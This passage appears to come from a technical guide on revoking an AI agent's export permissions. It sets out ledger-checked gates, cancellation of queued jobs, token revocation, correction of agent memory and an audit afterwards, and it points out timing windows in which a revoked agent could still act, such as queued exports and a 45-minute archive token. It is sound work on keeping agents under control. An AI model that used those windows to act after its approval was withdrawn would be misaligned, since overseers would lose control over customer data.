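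1. **Review the dependent grants.** The administrator finds that G2 depends on G1 and checks for any separate grant, such as G3. G2 existed only for the organisation's export, so it should end too. If the organisation suspects abuse, the administrator revokes first and reviews afterwards. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the automatic removal of dependent grants in simulated workflows. The human review rests on established practice in databases.

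2. **Record the revocation.** At 9:00 the administrator enters the revocation in the ledger, together with the time of the decision and the name of the person who made it. The gate reads the ledger at every request, so it refuses new exports from then on. Choi and colleagues and Santos-Grueiro both tested gates of this kind, though not in an organisation's everyday work.

3. **Stop queued actions.** The administrator cancels the waiting export. The queue software also checks permission again as each remaining job starts, in case a copy was missed. CommitGate passed tests of this final check, refusing all 28 LangChain writes that were waiting when their approval lapsed. PORTICO's tests handled one request at a time, so they say little about queues. If the approval service issued a ten-second reservation just before 9:00, an export could still begin until about 9:00:12 with clocks accurate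 to within a second. A long export that has already begun needs a check before each batch, a precaution that these studies did not test.

4. **Cancel the tokens.** The administrator cancels the access and refresh tokens and asks the archive's separate issuer to do the same. The database host should refuse the next call, and the conversion service should stop accepting calls by 9:01. The archive may continue until 9:45, or longer if its issuer still allows renewals. If only the gate holds the archive token, the agent can't use the remaining 45 minutes. This step rests on established practice with access tokens.

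5. **Correct the agents' context and memory.** The organisation notifies both agents, and the software replaces any pinned copy of G2 and marks notes such as "exports approved" as withdrawn. PORTICO doesn't change what a model remembers, so this has to happen separately. Experiments support notices and pinned rules individually, but not the updating of pinned grants after a revocation. The administrator also deletes customer records that the agents no longer have a reason to keep, which is ordinary data-protection practice.

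6. **Examine the audit record.** After 9:45, the administrator compares the three services' logs with the ledger and looks for exports since 8:40. PORTICO's records are a useful model because they list the task, requested action, target, grant, decision and reason. The studies used such logs to score experiments, but did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct a real incident from them, so this step rests mainly on established practice. The administrator then sends each service a request that relies on the old grant and confirms that the service refuses it. The request should ask for a dummy record, so that a service that wrongly accepts it releases no customer data.
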